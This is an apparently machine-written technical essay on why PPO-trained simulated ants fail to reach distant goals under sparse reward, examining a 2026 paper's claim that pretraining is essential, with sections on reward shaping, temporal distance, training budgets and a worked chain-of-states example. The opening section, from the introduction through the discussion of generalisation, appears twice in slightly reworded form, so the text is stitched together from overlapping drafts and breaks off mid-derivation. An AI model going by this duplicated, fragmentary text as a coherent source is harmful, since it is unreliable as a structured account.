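# Reaching distant goals in reinforcement learning, from scratch and after pretraining

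## What it means for an agent to reach a goal beyond its initial region

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. One of the simplest tasks for a robot trained this way is to go to a given place. An agent that begins with random behaviour and earns a reward only on arrival often learns to reach goals near its starting point but never the distant ones, even when its body could easily cover the distance. Some researchers first train the agent in another way and then set the goal. Whether that helps, or is needed at all, depends on what "reach" and "distant" mean, and researchers use both words loosely.

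### States, actions and episodes

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to reinforcement learning, describes the standard setup as a loop. At each step the agent receives the state of its world (in practice often only a partial observation of it) and picks an action. The world then changes, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, usually a neural network that outputs probabilities from which an action is drawn at random. An episode is one run from a starting state to a time limit or some other ending. Training from scratch means the network's weights start out random.

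The most common robot in this subject is the "ant", a simulated body with four two-part legs. *K-Myriad* (De Paola, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) trains a version in which each action is a set of eight numbers that become torques on the joints. The policy chooses a new action twelve times a second, and an episode lasts 600 steps, or 50 seconds. A goal is a spot on the ground, and the ant counts as having arrived when it comes within a metre of it. A policy that has to serve many goals receives the goal as an input along with the state, and is called a goal-conditioned policy.

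The agent tries to maximize the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most methods discount it by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, for some γ just below 1. With γ = 0.99, which De Paola and colleagues used when they trained ants towards goals, a reward of 1 counts for 0.37 at step 100 and about 0.002 at step 600. With γ = 0.999, it still counts for 0.55 at step 600. A common rule of thumb puts the discount horizon at 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Even if the agent reaches a goal far beyond that horizon, the reward adds very little to the discounted return.

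Researchers usually report a success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal. This rate means little without knowing how the goals were distributed. An ant that reached every goal within five metres of its start and none beyond would score 100 per cent if the goals were spread evenly over a disc of five-metre radius around the start, but about 6 per cent if the radius were twenty metres.

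### Sparse and dense reward, metres and steps

A sparse reward changes only when the agent reaches its goal, and its sign is a matter of convention. *DISCOVER* (2025), a study of learning to reach one distant target, gives the agent −1 at every step until it arrives and 0 once it has. Although the agent receives a reward at every step, if it never arrives its total is the same whatever it does, so it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one.

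A dense reward gives the agent a reward at every step, usually for progress. This helps, but the designer has to decide what counts as progress. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing. A known safeguard is to choose a function Φ that scores each state and add γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward at each step. Over a whole episode these additions cancel down to a constant, so the best policy does not change. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal in metres, then without discounting, a step that brings the ant three centimetres closer adds 0.03 to the reward.

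Measuring distance in metres can mislead the agent. If a wall stands between the ant and its goal, the route that works may begin by leading away from the goal, and a reward for closing the straight-line gap penalises those steps. The safeguard still holds, so the detour remains the best policy, but early in training, before the agent has ever reached the goal, the reward pulls it towards the wall. In *ChronoSRL*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) make the same point about mazes, where physical distance tends to trap agents in dead ends, and they argue for measuring distance in time.

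Temporal distance is the number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) defines it, in a deterministic environment, as the length of the shortest action sequence from the first state to the second, or infinity if there is none. It satisfies the triangle inequality, so going through a third state never shortens the distance. Unlike ordinary distance, it can differ between the two directions, since an agent can fall off a ledge in a few steps but may be unable to climb back.

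The distance to a goal in steps can be defined in two ways, and the results can differ greatly. *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025) uses the fewest steps in which one state could follow another, given the best policy and luck. Other work uses the expected number of steps under a particular policy. By that second definition, a spot twenty metres away might be 600 steps away for an ant that walks well. For an ant that cannot walk, the expected number of steps to the same spot is so large that it might as well be infinite.

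### How PPO learns, and from what

Much of the evidence comes from one algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats a short cycle. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it.

Each training cycle starts by running the current policy, typically in many simulated copies of the environment at once, and recording everything. De Paola and colleagues ran 300 simulated ants for 600 steps each, or 180,000 steps per cycle.

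Next it estimates which actions turned out better than expected. For this a second network, the value function V, learns to predict the return from each state. After every step PPO compares the prediction with what followed:

δ = reward + γV(next state) − V(state)

A positive δ means things went better than V predicted. PPO estimates an action's advantage by adding up the δs from that step onwards, with smaller weights on later ones.

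Then it changes the policy, making actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely, by a limited amount. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( r·A , clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

where "clip" holds r inside the given range and ε is usually about 0.2. Say an action had probability 0.30 and did well. Raising its probability improves the objective up to 0.36, and beyond that nothing more is gained. Had it done badly, the objective would stop rewarding a cut below 0.24. (The ant's torques vary continuously, so there the ratio is one of probability densities, but the rule is the same.) The clip takes away the incentive to move far without forbidding it, and OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a tutorial on the method, warns that a policy can still drift too far. It matters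 all the same. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. With ε = 0.2 the average was 0.82. Without any limit it was −0.39, worse than no training, mostly because one task went very badly.

After a few passes over the batch, PPO throws the data away and runs the new policy to collect more. The advantages were estimated for the old policy, so they apply less the longer PPO optimises against them.

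This last step makes PPO an on-policy method: it learns only from what its own current policy does. Off-policy methods can learn from anyone's behaviour, including human demonstrations. PPO gets no data from a place that none of its successive policies visits. If none of the 300 ants reaches the goal, every reward in the batch is zero, the value network settles on predicting zero, and the remaining advantages are noise. PPO explores only by drawing random actions from its latest policy. OpenAI notes that this randomness typically shrinks over training because the updates favour rewards already found, so the policy can get stuck. I think exploring with the latest policy also has a benefit, since an ant that has learned to walk to near goals strays farther than one that cannot walk.

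Failed episodes contain information that PPO, applied this way, does not use. If an ant sets out for one spot and ends at another, the episode still shows how to reach the second. Bohlinger and Peters build on methods that relabel such episodes as successes at reaching the place where the agent actually went.

### The initial reachable region and the physically reachable set

A simulated ant with a good gait could walk 20 metres in a 50-second episode. Before training, it applies new random torques to its joints twelve times a second. These mostly cancel out, so it twitches within a metre or two of where it started.

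The ant's initial reachable region is the metre or two around its start, which an untrained policy reaches within one episode often enough to learn from. Its physically reachable set extends to 20 metres and contains everything that at least one policy could reach within one episode. On open ground, a circle with a two-metre radius has one hundredth the area of one with a 20-metre radius, so 99 per cent of the places the ant could learn to reach lie outside its initial region. De Paola and colleagues use "initial reachable area" in the same sense, and their PPO-trained ants did well on goals within 4.5 metres and poorly beyond.

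The phrase "often enough to notice" makes the edge of the region blurry and ties the region to the training budget as well as to the body. The runs towards goals lasted ten million steps, or about 16,700 episodes. If the untrained ant hits a spot once in a thousand episodes, it would reach that spot about 17 times during a run even if it never improved, and a learner might build on those arrivals. If it hits a spot once in a million episodes, it would most likely not reach it at all during the run. Both spots are "reachable" in a looser sense, because the ant has a non-zero chance of hitting either one.

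Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020) define a more exact counterpart of the larger set in *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs*. They call a state L-controllable if some policy reaches it from the start in at most L steps on average. This notion is close to the ant's episode limit but not the same, because the episode limit is a hard cut-off rather than an average. In one of their examples, chance alone decides which of several states follows the start, and all of those states lead to the same final state. No policy can choose among the middle states, so with L = 3 none of them is controllable, but the final state is, even though it is farther away.

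They also cite a result by Lim and Auer that finding every L-controllable state can take a number of exploration steps that grows exponentially with L, because the agent may have to pass through states it cannot reliably reach. A goal can therefore be physically reachable and still take an impractical number of steps to find. Their own algorithm targets a smaller set of states. It works outward from the start and adds a state only once it has a policy for reaching that state through states it already controls.

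### Two questions inside the word "generalise"

De Paola and colleagues conclude that "PPO alone struggles to generalize to distant goals". They observed poor performance on distant goals "even after extended training", which most people in machine learning would call a failure to learn. "Generalize" is thus used both for whether an agent learns to reach distant goals during training and for whether it can reach goals it was not trained on.

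One question is whether an agent that trains on a distant goal learns to reach it. This is learning a distant goal, the setting of *DISCOVER*, where the agent may practise on anything along the way but the final test covers only one target goal. The obstacle is mostly exploration, because the early policy does not go where the reward is.

Reaching a goal beyond the initial region can also mean that an agent trained only on near goals reaches distant ones with no further training. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, named this horizon generalisation. They define a policy as generalising over the horizon if, for a fixed temporal distance c, being optimal for every start and goal less than c apart makes it optimal for all starts and goals. They prove that such policies exist under certain assumptions. The agent never gets a reward for reaching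 a distant goal, so what it learned on near ones has to carry over.

Reaching one distant goal and reaching many nearby goals are different skills, and an agent can have one without the other. A simulated ant trained on a single distant goal may reach that spot but fail to reach any other. An ant that always reaches nearby goals may still wander off course on the way to a distant one.

The definition has a demanding premise that is easy to miss. The near goals have to be mastered *everywhere*, from every starting state.

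## What it means for an agent to reach a goal beyond its initial region

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. One simple task is moving a robot to a given place. If the agent begins with random behaviour and earns a reward only on arrival, it often learns to reach goals near its starting point but never distant ones, even when the robot could easily cover the distance. Some researchers therefore train the agent in another way before setting the goal. Whether this helps, or is needed at all, depends on what "reach" and "distant" mean, and researchers use both words loosely.

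### States, actions and episodes

Reinforcement learning is usually described as a loop, as in OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to the field. At each step, the agent receives the state of its world (in practice often only a partial observation of it) and picks an action. The world changes and the agent receives a reward. The agent picks actions using a policy, usually a neural network that outputs probabilities from which an action is drawn at random. An episode is one run from a starting state to a time limit or some other ending. Training from scratch means starting with random network weights.

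The most common robot in this research is the "ant", a simulated body with four two-part legs. In the version described in *K-Myriad* (De Paola, Mutti and colleagues, 2026), each action is a set of eight numbers that determine the torques on the joints. The policy chooses an action twelve times a second, and an episode lasts 600 steps, or 50 seconds. A goal is a spot on the ground, and the ant reaches it by coming within a metre of it. A policy that has to reach many different goals takes the goal as an input along with the state, and is called a goal-conditioned policy.

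The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Most methods discount it by multiplying a reward at step t by γ^t, for some γ just below 1. With γ = 0.99, which De Paola and colleagues used when they trained ants to reach goals, a reward of 1 counts for 0.37 at step 100 and about 0.002 at step 600. With γ = 0.999, it still counts for 0.55 at step 600. A common rule of thumb puts the discount horizon at 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. A reward for reaching a goal long after that horizon adds very little to the discounted return.

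Researchers usually report a success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the goals were distributed. A simulated ant that reached only the goals within five metres of its start, and all of those, would score 100 per cent on goals spread evenly over a disc of five-metre radius around that start, but about 6 per cent if the radius were twenty metres.

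### Sparse and dense reward, metres and steps

A sparse reward changes only when the agent reaches the goal, and its sign is a matter of convention. *DISCOVER* (2025), a study of learning to reach one distant target, gives the agent −1 at every step until it arrives and 0 once it has. An agent that never arrives gets the same total on every attempt, whatever it does, so it can't tell from the reward which attempts were better.

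A dense reward gives the agent feedback at every step, usually for progress. This helps, but the designer has to decide what counts as progress. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing. A known safeguard is to choose a function Φ that scores each state and add γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward at each step. These additions sum to a constant over an episode, so the best policy doesn't change. For example, if Φ is minus the distance to the goal in metres, and we ignore discounting, a step that brings the ant three centimetres closer adds 0.03 to the reward.

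Measuring distance in metres can mislead the ant when a wall stands between it and its goal. The route that works may begin by leading away from the goal, and a reward for reducing the straight-line distance penalises those steps. The safeguard still holds, so the detour remains the best policy, but early in training the ant has never reached the goal and the reward only draws it towards the wall. *ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) makes the same point about mazes, where physical distance easily traps agents in dead ends, and measures distance in time instead.

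Temporal distance is the number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. For deterministic environments, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) defines it as the length of the shortest action sequence from the first state to the second, or as infinite if there is none. It obeys the triangle inequality, so going through a third state never takes fewer steps than the shortest route. Unlike ordinary distance, it can depend on direction; for example, an agent may fall off a ledge in a few steps and be unable to climb back.

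Distance in steps can be defined in two ways, and the results can differ greatly. *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025) uses the fewest steps in which one state could possibly follow another, under any policy and however lucky the outcomes. Other work uses the expected number of steps under a particular policy. By that second measure, a spot twenty metres away might be 600 steps off for an ant that walks well, but effectively infinitely far for an ant that cannot walk.

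### How PPO learns, and from what

Much of the evidence comes from one algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which repeats a short cycle.

Each training cycle starts by running the current policy, typically in many simulated copies of the environment at once, and recording every step. De Paola and colleagues ran 300 simulated ants for 600 steps each, or 180,000 steps per cycle.

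Next it estimates which actions turned out better than expected. For this a second network, the value function V, learns to predict the return from each state. After every step PPO compares the prediction with what followed:

δ = reward + γV(next state) − V(state)

A positive δ means things went better than V predicted. PPO estimates an action's advantage by adding up the δs from the step where the action was taken onwards, with smaller weights on later ones.

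Then it changes the policy, making actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely, by a limited amount. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( r·A , clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

where "clip" holds r inside the given range and ε is usually about 0.2. Say an action had probability 0.30 and did well. Raising its probability improves the objective up to 0.36, and going further gains nothing. Had it done badly, the objective would stop rewarding a cut below 0.24. (The ant's torques vary continuously, so there the ratio is one of probability densities, but the rule is the same.) The clip takes away the incentive to move far without forbidding it, and OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a tutorial on the method, warns that a policy can still drift too far. It matters all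 the same. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated robot tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. With ε = 0.2 the average was 0.82. Without any limit it was −0.39, worse than no training, because one task went very badly.

After a few passes over the batch, PPO discards the data and collects more with the new policy, because the advantages were estimated for the old policy and apply less as the new one moves away from it.

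This last step makes PPO an on-policy method, meaning it learns only from its current policy's behaviour. Off-policy methods can also learn from other behaviour, including human demonstrations. PPO gets no reward signal from places that none of its successive policies visits. If none of the 300 ants reaches the goal, every reward in the batch is zero, the value network settles on predicting zero, and the remaining advantages are noise. PPO explores only by drawing random actions from its latest policy. OpenAI notes that this randomness typically shrinks over training because the updates favour rewards the agent has already found, so the policy can get stuck. Exploring from the latest policy probably has some benefit too, since an ant that has learned to walk to near goals strays farther than one that cannot walk.

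Failed episodes contain information that plain PPO does not use. If an ant sets out for one spot and ends at another, the episode shows how to reach the second. Bohlinger and Peters build on methods that relabel such episodes as successes at reaching the place where the agent happened to go.

### The initial reachable region and the physically reachable set

Suppose an ant with a good gait could walk 20 metres in its 50-second episode, or 0.4 metres a second. Before training, it applies new random torques to its joints twelve times a second. The pushes mostly cancel, so it twitches about within a metre or two of where it began.

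That metre or two is the ant's initial reachable region, the places an untrained policy reaches within one episode often enough to learn from. The 20 metres mark its physically reachable set, the places that some policy could reach within one episode. On open ground, a circle with a two-metre radius has 1 per cent of the area of one with a 20-metre radius, so in this example 99 per cent of the places the ant could learn to reach lie outside the region where its learning starts. De Paola and colleagues use "initial reachable area" in much the same sense. Their PPO agents did well on goals within 4.5 metres and poorly beyond, but that figure marks where training worked, not how far an untrained ant gets.

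"Often enough to notice" gives the region a blurry edge and makes it depend on the training budget as well as the body. Their standard runs towards goals lasted ten million steps, or some 16,700 episodes. If the untrained ant hits a spot once in a thousand episodes, it would arrive about 17 times in such a run even if it never improved, and a learner might build on those arrivals. If it hits the spot once in a million episodes, it would most likely never arrive during the run. Both spots are "reachable" in the looser sense that the ant has a non-zero chance of hitting them.

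*Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020) defines a more exact counterpart to the larger set. It calls a state L-controllable if some policy reaches it from the start in at most L steps on average. This is similar to the ant's episode limit but not the same, because the ant's limit is a hard cut-off rather than an average. In one of the paper's examples, chance alone decides which of several states follows the start, and a single state farther on can be reached from all of them. With L = 3, the farther state is controllable but none of the middle states are, because no policy can choose among them.

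Lim and Auer showed that finding every L-controllable state can take a number of exploration steps that grows exponentially with L, since the way to some of these states may run through others that the agent cannot reliably reach. An algorithm can avoid this by looking for fewer states. It works outward from the start and adds a state only once it has a policy that reaches it through states it already controls. So a goal can be physically reachable and still take an impractical number of steps to find.

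### Two questions inside the word "generalise"

De Paola and colleagues conclude that "PPO alone struggles to generalize to distant goals". They observed that PPO performed poorly on distant goals "even after extended training", which most people in machine learning would call a failure to learn. "Generalize" can therefore refer either to whether an agent learns to reach distant goals through training or to whether it can reach goals it was not trained on.

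One question is whether an agent that trains on a distant goal comes to reach it. This is learning a distant goal, and it is the setting of *DISCOVER*, where the agent may practise on anything during training but is tested only on a single target goal. The difficulty is mostly exploration, because the early policy does not reach the reward.

The other question is whether an agent that has trained only on near goals, and so has never been rewarded for reaching a distant one, can reach distant goals with no further training. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) named this horizon generalisation in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Under their definition, a policy generalises over the horizon if, for a fixed temporal distance c, being optimal for every start and goal less than c apart makes it optimal for all starts and goals. They prove that such policies exist under certain assumptions.

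An agent can reach some goals reliably and still fail at others. A simulated ant trained on one distant goal may learn to reach that spot and fail everywhere else, while an ant that handles short trips very well may still wander off course on a long one.

The formal definition has a demanding premise: the agent must master near goals from every starting state. Suppose one ant starts at random points across a large field and trains on goals at most ten metres away. A forty-metre trip is new to it, but it knows all the ground on the way. A second ant always starts in the centre and never leaves a ten-metre circle, so it has never visited the place where a goal forty metres out lies. The claim by Myers and colleagues covers only the first ant. They exclude completely unseen states unless one can assume some symmetry in the world. On flat empty ground, where one patch is much like another, the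 second ant might still reach the goal, but in a maze its training would give it little help.

An agent that fails to reach its goal has a different fault from the agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which keep their skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal. One of those agents trained on a game in which a coin was always at the end of the level. When the coin was moved, the agent usually ignored it and ran competently to the end.

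Most of the evidence concerns learning to reach a distant goal. Experiments that train simulated ants from scratch with PPO on near and far goals show where that learning stops, and a chain of states simple enough for exact arithmetic gives a reason why. Indoor navigation experiments test whether progress rewards or human demonstrations get around the problem. Pretraining is any training before the agent receives the goal or its reward, and fine-tuning continues that training on the goal itself. Work on both examines the same problem in agents with a head start. Curricula, which order goals or starting states from easy to hard, and contrastive learning, which has reached single distant goals from scratch, raise doubts about how necessary a head start is. The evidence on horizon generalisation comes from ants that Myers and colleagues trained on goals within ten metres and then sent farther.

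## A simulated ant trained with PPO on near and distant goals

*K-Myriad* is mainly about a way of pretraining ants, with an ant that had no pretraining as the baseline. De Paola and colleagues gave this ant goals in a ring around its starting point, and it did poorly. In an appendix, they moved the goals closer and trained ants from scratch again, and the success rate was high. Together, the results are a simple demonstration that PPO learns near goals and fails on distant ones. But the training run was short, some of its settings are in doubt, and the experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion that De Paola and colleagues drew about pretraining.

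### The task

The ants started on a flat, empty plane in Isaac Lab, a simulator that runs many copies of a robot in parallel on one graphics card. At each step the policy received 62 numbers about the ant's body, including its position, speed, joint angles, previous action and the forces on its four feet. The simulator multiplied the policy's eight outputs, each between −1 and 1, by 7.5 to get the joint torques.

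The reward was sparse, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and every episode ran for the full 50 seconds. An ant that rolled onto its back after three seconds and could not get up stayed there for the remaining 47, and PPO trained on those steps too.

Because of the one-metre margin, an ant with a goal 4.5 metres away needs to cover only 3.5 metres. In a 50-second episode, that takes an average speed of 7 centimetres a second, which is well within the ant's physical ability. The pretrained ants in the same study are more direct evidence of this, since they learned to reach goals in the outer ring within the same 600 steps.

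### Near goals learned, far goals not

De Paola and colleagues compared goals within 4.5 metres of the start with goals farther away. They extended training without pretraining from the standard 10 million steps to 15 million. The median success rate over six runs rose steadily to a high level on the near goals but stayed low on the far goals, even with the extra training. They concluded that pretraining is "essential to effectively solve tasks that lie outside the agent's initial reachable area".

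The ants in the far condition trained on far goals throughout, so this was a failure to learn and is not evidence for or against horizon generalisation.

The boundary at 4.5 metres is less firmly established than it looks. The caption describes the circle as the region where PPO without pretraining performs well, which suggests that the circle was drawn after the results were known. If so, we should expect ants to do well inside it.

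The other is the median. Learning from a sparse reward tends to be all or nothing, because only runs that happen to reach the goal early have a reward to learn from. If two of six runs had solved the far goals completely, the median would still show failure. The spread they plot around the median covers the middle half of the runs, so it would only partly reveal those successes.

In the main comparison, De Paola and colleagues trained several randomly initialised versions of the baseline policy's output layers and kept the best performer. Unlucky initialisation is therefore not a good explanation for the baseline's failure there.

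### Whether the ant was told its goal

How to interpret the result for distant goals depends on whether De Paola and colleagues trained one policy for many goals or a separate policy for each goal. They write that they sampled goal locations in a ring, and they report success "across goal locations", which could describe either setup.

The paper's list of the 62 observations contains no goal coordinates, but it does include the ant's direction relative to a "fixed distant target", which is left over from the simulator's default task of running towards a faraway point. With the usual sizes for the listed features (24 numbers for the forces and torques at the feet, 16 for the joints, and so on), the total is 61 or 62, which leaves no room for two more numbers giving the goal's position. The paper also explains the success of its best pretrained ants by noting that the chosen policy already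 visited states close to "the goal", and the singular only makes sense if each run had one goal. Most likely, each run had a single fixed goal, and the ant had to discover the goal's location from the reward.

On that reading, a run with a goal eight metres out has no easier goals along the way, so every reward is zero until one of the 300 ants strays seven metres. The near and far conditions then differ in whether learning can start, and an ant in the far condition gets no reward for learning to walk, which it must do to reach the goal.

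Suppose instead that one policy had to serve all the goals without being told which one was active. It could do well on near goals by walking in a circle around the start. A circle with a radius of three metres is about 19 metres long and passes within a metre of every goal between two and four metres from the start, so an ant that can walk 20 metres in an episode could finish it. At a radius of eight metres the circle is 50 metres long, and the same ant would miss most of the goals. With such a policy, even a perfect learner would score well on near goals and badly on distant ones, and the experiment would show very little about exploration.

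A third possibility is that De Paola and colleagues computed the "distant target" observations from the current goal. A single, truly goal-conditioned policy could then have learned to follow the observed direction to any goal. Its failure on far goals would be the most interesting of the three cases, because the policy would have been given the goal's direction. But they describe the target as fixed, so this possibility seems the least likely.

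None of the readings includes a run that mixed near and far goals, so the ablation leaves open whether far goals are hard for PPO in general or only when it trains on them alone. In a mixed run, a policy that could see its goal might have learned to walk on the near goals and then used that skill to reach the far ones.

### Fifty-six rounds of data

Each round of data took 180,000 steps, so ten million steps allowed about 56 rounds, and the extended run had about 83. That left few chances to try a new policy, see where the ant went and adjust.

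Other researchers who train simulated ants with PPO divide up their steps very differently. *FARL* (2026), which presents an automated system for designing reinforcement-learning set-ups, includes a plain PPO ant as a control. That ant also trains for 10 million steps, but in rounds of 2,048, so PPO revises its policy nearly 4,900 times. *IsaacGymEnvs-Ant-PPO*, a trained ant from skrl, an open-source library of learning algorithms, was trained with 4,096 copies in rounds of 16 steps per copy. skrl's example script runs for 8,000 steps per copy, or 500 rounds.

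| Set-up | Reward | Copies | Steps per round | Rounds | Total steps | Policy learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Paola and colleagues, no pretraining | sparse | 300 | 180,000 | 56 (extended run: 83) | 10 million (15 million) | 0.00001 |
| *FARL* control | dense | 8 | 2,048 | 4,883 | 10 million | 0.0003 |
| skrl example | dense | 4,096 | 65,536 | 500 | 33 million | 0.0003, then adaptive |

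The other two ants earn a dense reward for running, so they don't show that their settings would have worked here. Large rounds also make some sense when rewards are rare. If one episode in a thousand reaches the goal, a round of 300 episodes has about a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one success, while a round of 2,048 steps holds only three or four episodes and would nearly always contain none. Round size doesn't change the average number of successes per million steps, but it does change how often PPO updates on one. With 56 rounds of 300 episodes, about 14 would contain a success.

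De Paola and colleagues write that they lowered the policy's learning rate (how far each update moves the network's weights), the entropy coefficient (the size of the bonus for keeping actions random) and the clipping range for the pretrained ants, so that fine-tuning would not wipe out what the ants had learned. In their table of settings, the entropy coefficient and the clipping range differ between the ants, but the policy learning rate is 0.00001 for all of them, including the ant that starts from random weights.

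Either the table or the sentence is wrong. If the table is wrong, the ant without pretraining had a higher learning rate that they don't report. If the table is right, it trained at a rate chosen to protect pretrained skills, even though it had none. That rate is 30 times lower than in the other two set-ups. De Paola and colleagues used 0.0002 to 0.0005, which is 20 to 50 times higher, when they pretrained ants from random weights.

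The ant's training run without pretraining made ten passes over each round's data in batches of 19,200 steps, or roughly 5,000 updates over the 56 rounds. PPO code usually uses the Adam optimiser, which moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each update. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight could move by only about 0.05 over the whole run if every update pushed it the same way, and by much less if the updates were noisy. The *FARL* control made about 1.5 million updates at 30 times the learning rate.

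The ants learned to reach near goals. If De Paola and colleagues used the same settings for distant goals, as the comparison implies, the learning rate can't have been too low to learn anything. But it may have been too low for the ants' range to grow outward within 56 rounds, and an ablation over distance alone can't distinguish this from a limit of PPO itself.

### PPO ants with larger budgets

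Nobody seems to have repeated the near-and-far comparison with more data. The closest experiment is an earlier one that supports half of the result. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, built a set of fast simulated tasks and ran several standard algorithms on them. In their open-ground ant task, the ant has to come within 0.5 of a random point on a circle of radius 10 around the start. They trained PPO with a sparse reward, using 4,096 copies of the environment and 50 million steps, five times the standard budget of De Paola and colleagues. Over ten runs per task, PPO "performs poorly across all tasks", which they attribute to the sparse reward.

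The goals in their tests came from the same distribution as the goals in training, so this too was a failure to learn. It suggests that a few times more data would not have rescued the ants in *K-Myriad*. It isn't decisive, because PPO had a handicap of its own. Its discount factor was 0.97, where the other algorithms had 0.99. At 0.97 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 5 per cent of its value, and one 200 steps away for about 0.2 per cent. Even if some ants did arrive, their first steps towards the goal would have earned almost no credit. (The reason the signal shrinks with distance, even for a well-tuned learner, is a separate matter and easier to see on a chain of states.)

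In the same tasks, Bortkiewicz and colleagues got much better results from contrastive reinforcement learning, the best of the methods they compared. It trains from scratch without a reward by learning which states tend to follow which. So an ant can learn to reach a goal at radius 10 without pretraining, although not with plain PPO and a sparse reward.

PPO did better once it had a dense reward. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026) used three tasks from the same collection: a robot arm, the ant on open ground and the ant in a U-shaped maze. Their PPO baseline started from the settings that Bortkiewicz and colleagues had published. For the ant, the dense reward combined speed towards the goal, a bonus for staying in a healthy pose and a penalty for large torques. Training ran for 80 million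 steps in 512 copies of the environment, with ten runs per task.

They also tested a version of PPO that uses no reward. A contrastive network supplies the advantages, and the clipped update is unchanged. This version averaged 0.81, on a scale normalised to run from 0 to 1, across three continuous-control tasks, two with ants and one with a wheeled robot. PPO with the dense reward averaged higher still. These averages do not give the ant's success rate on its own, but if dense-reward PPO had failed on the ant tasks as sparse-reward PPO did, it is hard to see how it could have had the higher average.

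The two studies differ in the reward, the number of copies and the length of training, so the improvement is not all due to the reward. The reward is still the most likely cause, because PPO made little progress in 50 million steps with a sparse reward, and 80 million steps is not vastly more. The PPO update can evidently train an ant to walk to a goal well beyond the reach of random movements if the ant gets feedback before it arrives.

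### Why "essential" is too strong

The experiment compares ants with and without pretraining under one algorithm, one kind of reward and a fixed budget. It can show that pretraining was enough to get the ants to the far goals, but not that it is essential, which would mean an agent can't learn distant goals without it. The dense-reward and contrastive ants reached far goals by other means.

The amounts of training were also unequal. Each pretrained policy, or group of policies, practiced for 120 million simulator steps before its 10 million steps of goal training. The ant without pretraining had 10 million steps in total, or 15 million in the extended run. A fair test of whether pretraining is necessary would train an ant from scratch for the full 130 million steps, at a learning rate suited to random weights. De Paola and colleagues report that a 10-million-step run took about 25 minutes,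 so this control would take only five or six hours at the same speed. I would guess that the ant would still fail on the farther goals if the reward stayed sparse and each run had only one goal, given how PPO did with 50 million steps elsewhere.

De Paola and colleagues are more careful in the main text, where they say that both forms of pretraining beat a random start "within the limited interaction budget considered" and point out that the untrained ant has to learn to walk before it can learn to reach anything. The experiment supports that narrower claim. The stronger claim appears only in the appendix, next to the near-and-far comparison. Supporting it would take a longer run from scratch or an attempt to help the ant by some means other than pretraining, and the comparison includes neither.

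## Why the learning signal vanishes with distance, worked through on a chain of states

PPO is a policy gradient method. It changes the policy's weights a little at a time along the gradient, the direction that raises the expected return fastest. When the gradient is close to zero, PPO has almost no signal to learn from, and under a sparse reward the gradient shrinks very fast as the goal moves farther from the start. A row of numbered states shows why.

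Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, write the gradient in its standard form:

∇V(s₀) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ ∇log π(a|s) · Q(s,a) ]

V(s₀) is the expected discounted return from the starting state s₀. π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the change of weights that makes the action more likely. Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking that action and following the policy afterward. E averages over the states and actions that the policy produces, giving earlier ones more weight. The method reinforces each action in proportion to the return that tends to follow it.

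If a policy never reaches a reward, Q is zero for every action it takes, so the average that gives the gradient is zero too. The gradient is zero here because the policy has learned nothing, whereas a zero gradient normally means that no small change can improve the policy.

PPO estimates the gradient from a batch of samples, and a batch can contain no reward even when the policy has a small chance of finding one. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studied this in simulated auctions, where a bid below the rival's wins nothing. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, a batch of zero returns gives an update of exactly zero. A learned value function like PPO's makes the updates non-zero, but they may not lead back towards reward. Agents can also lose the signal after finding it. At one learning rate, all three runs with a learned value function improved at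 first, then fell to almost no reward and stayed there. PPO's clipping is meant to prevent updates large enough to cause this, but Kumar and colleagues did not test PPO.

### One step forward, three steps back

This section uses a hypothetical chain of states numbered from 0 to n, with the only reward at n. From state 0 the agent always moves to state 1. In every other state it has four actions, of which one moves it forward one state and three move it back one state. Before training, it chooses among these four with equal probability.

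Let h(k) be the chance that an agent in state k gets to n before it falls back to 0. It advances a quarter of the time, so

h(k) = ¼·h(k+1) + ¾·h(k−1)

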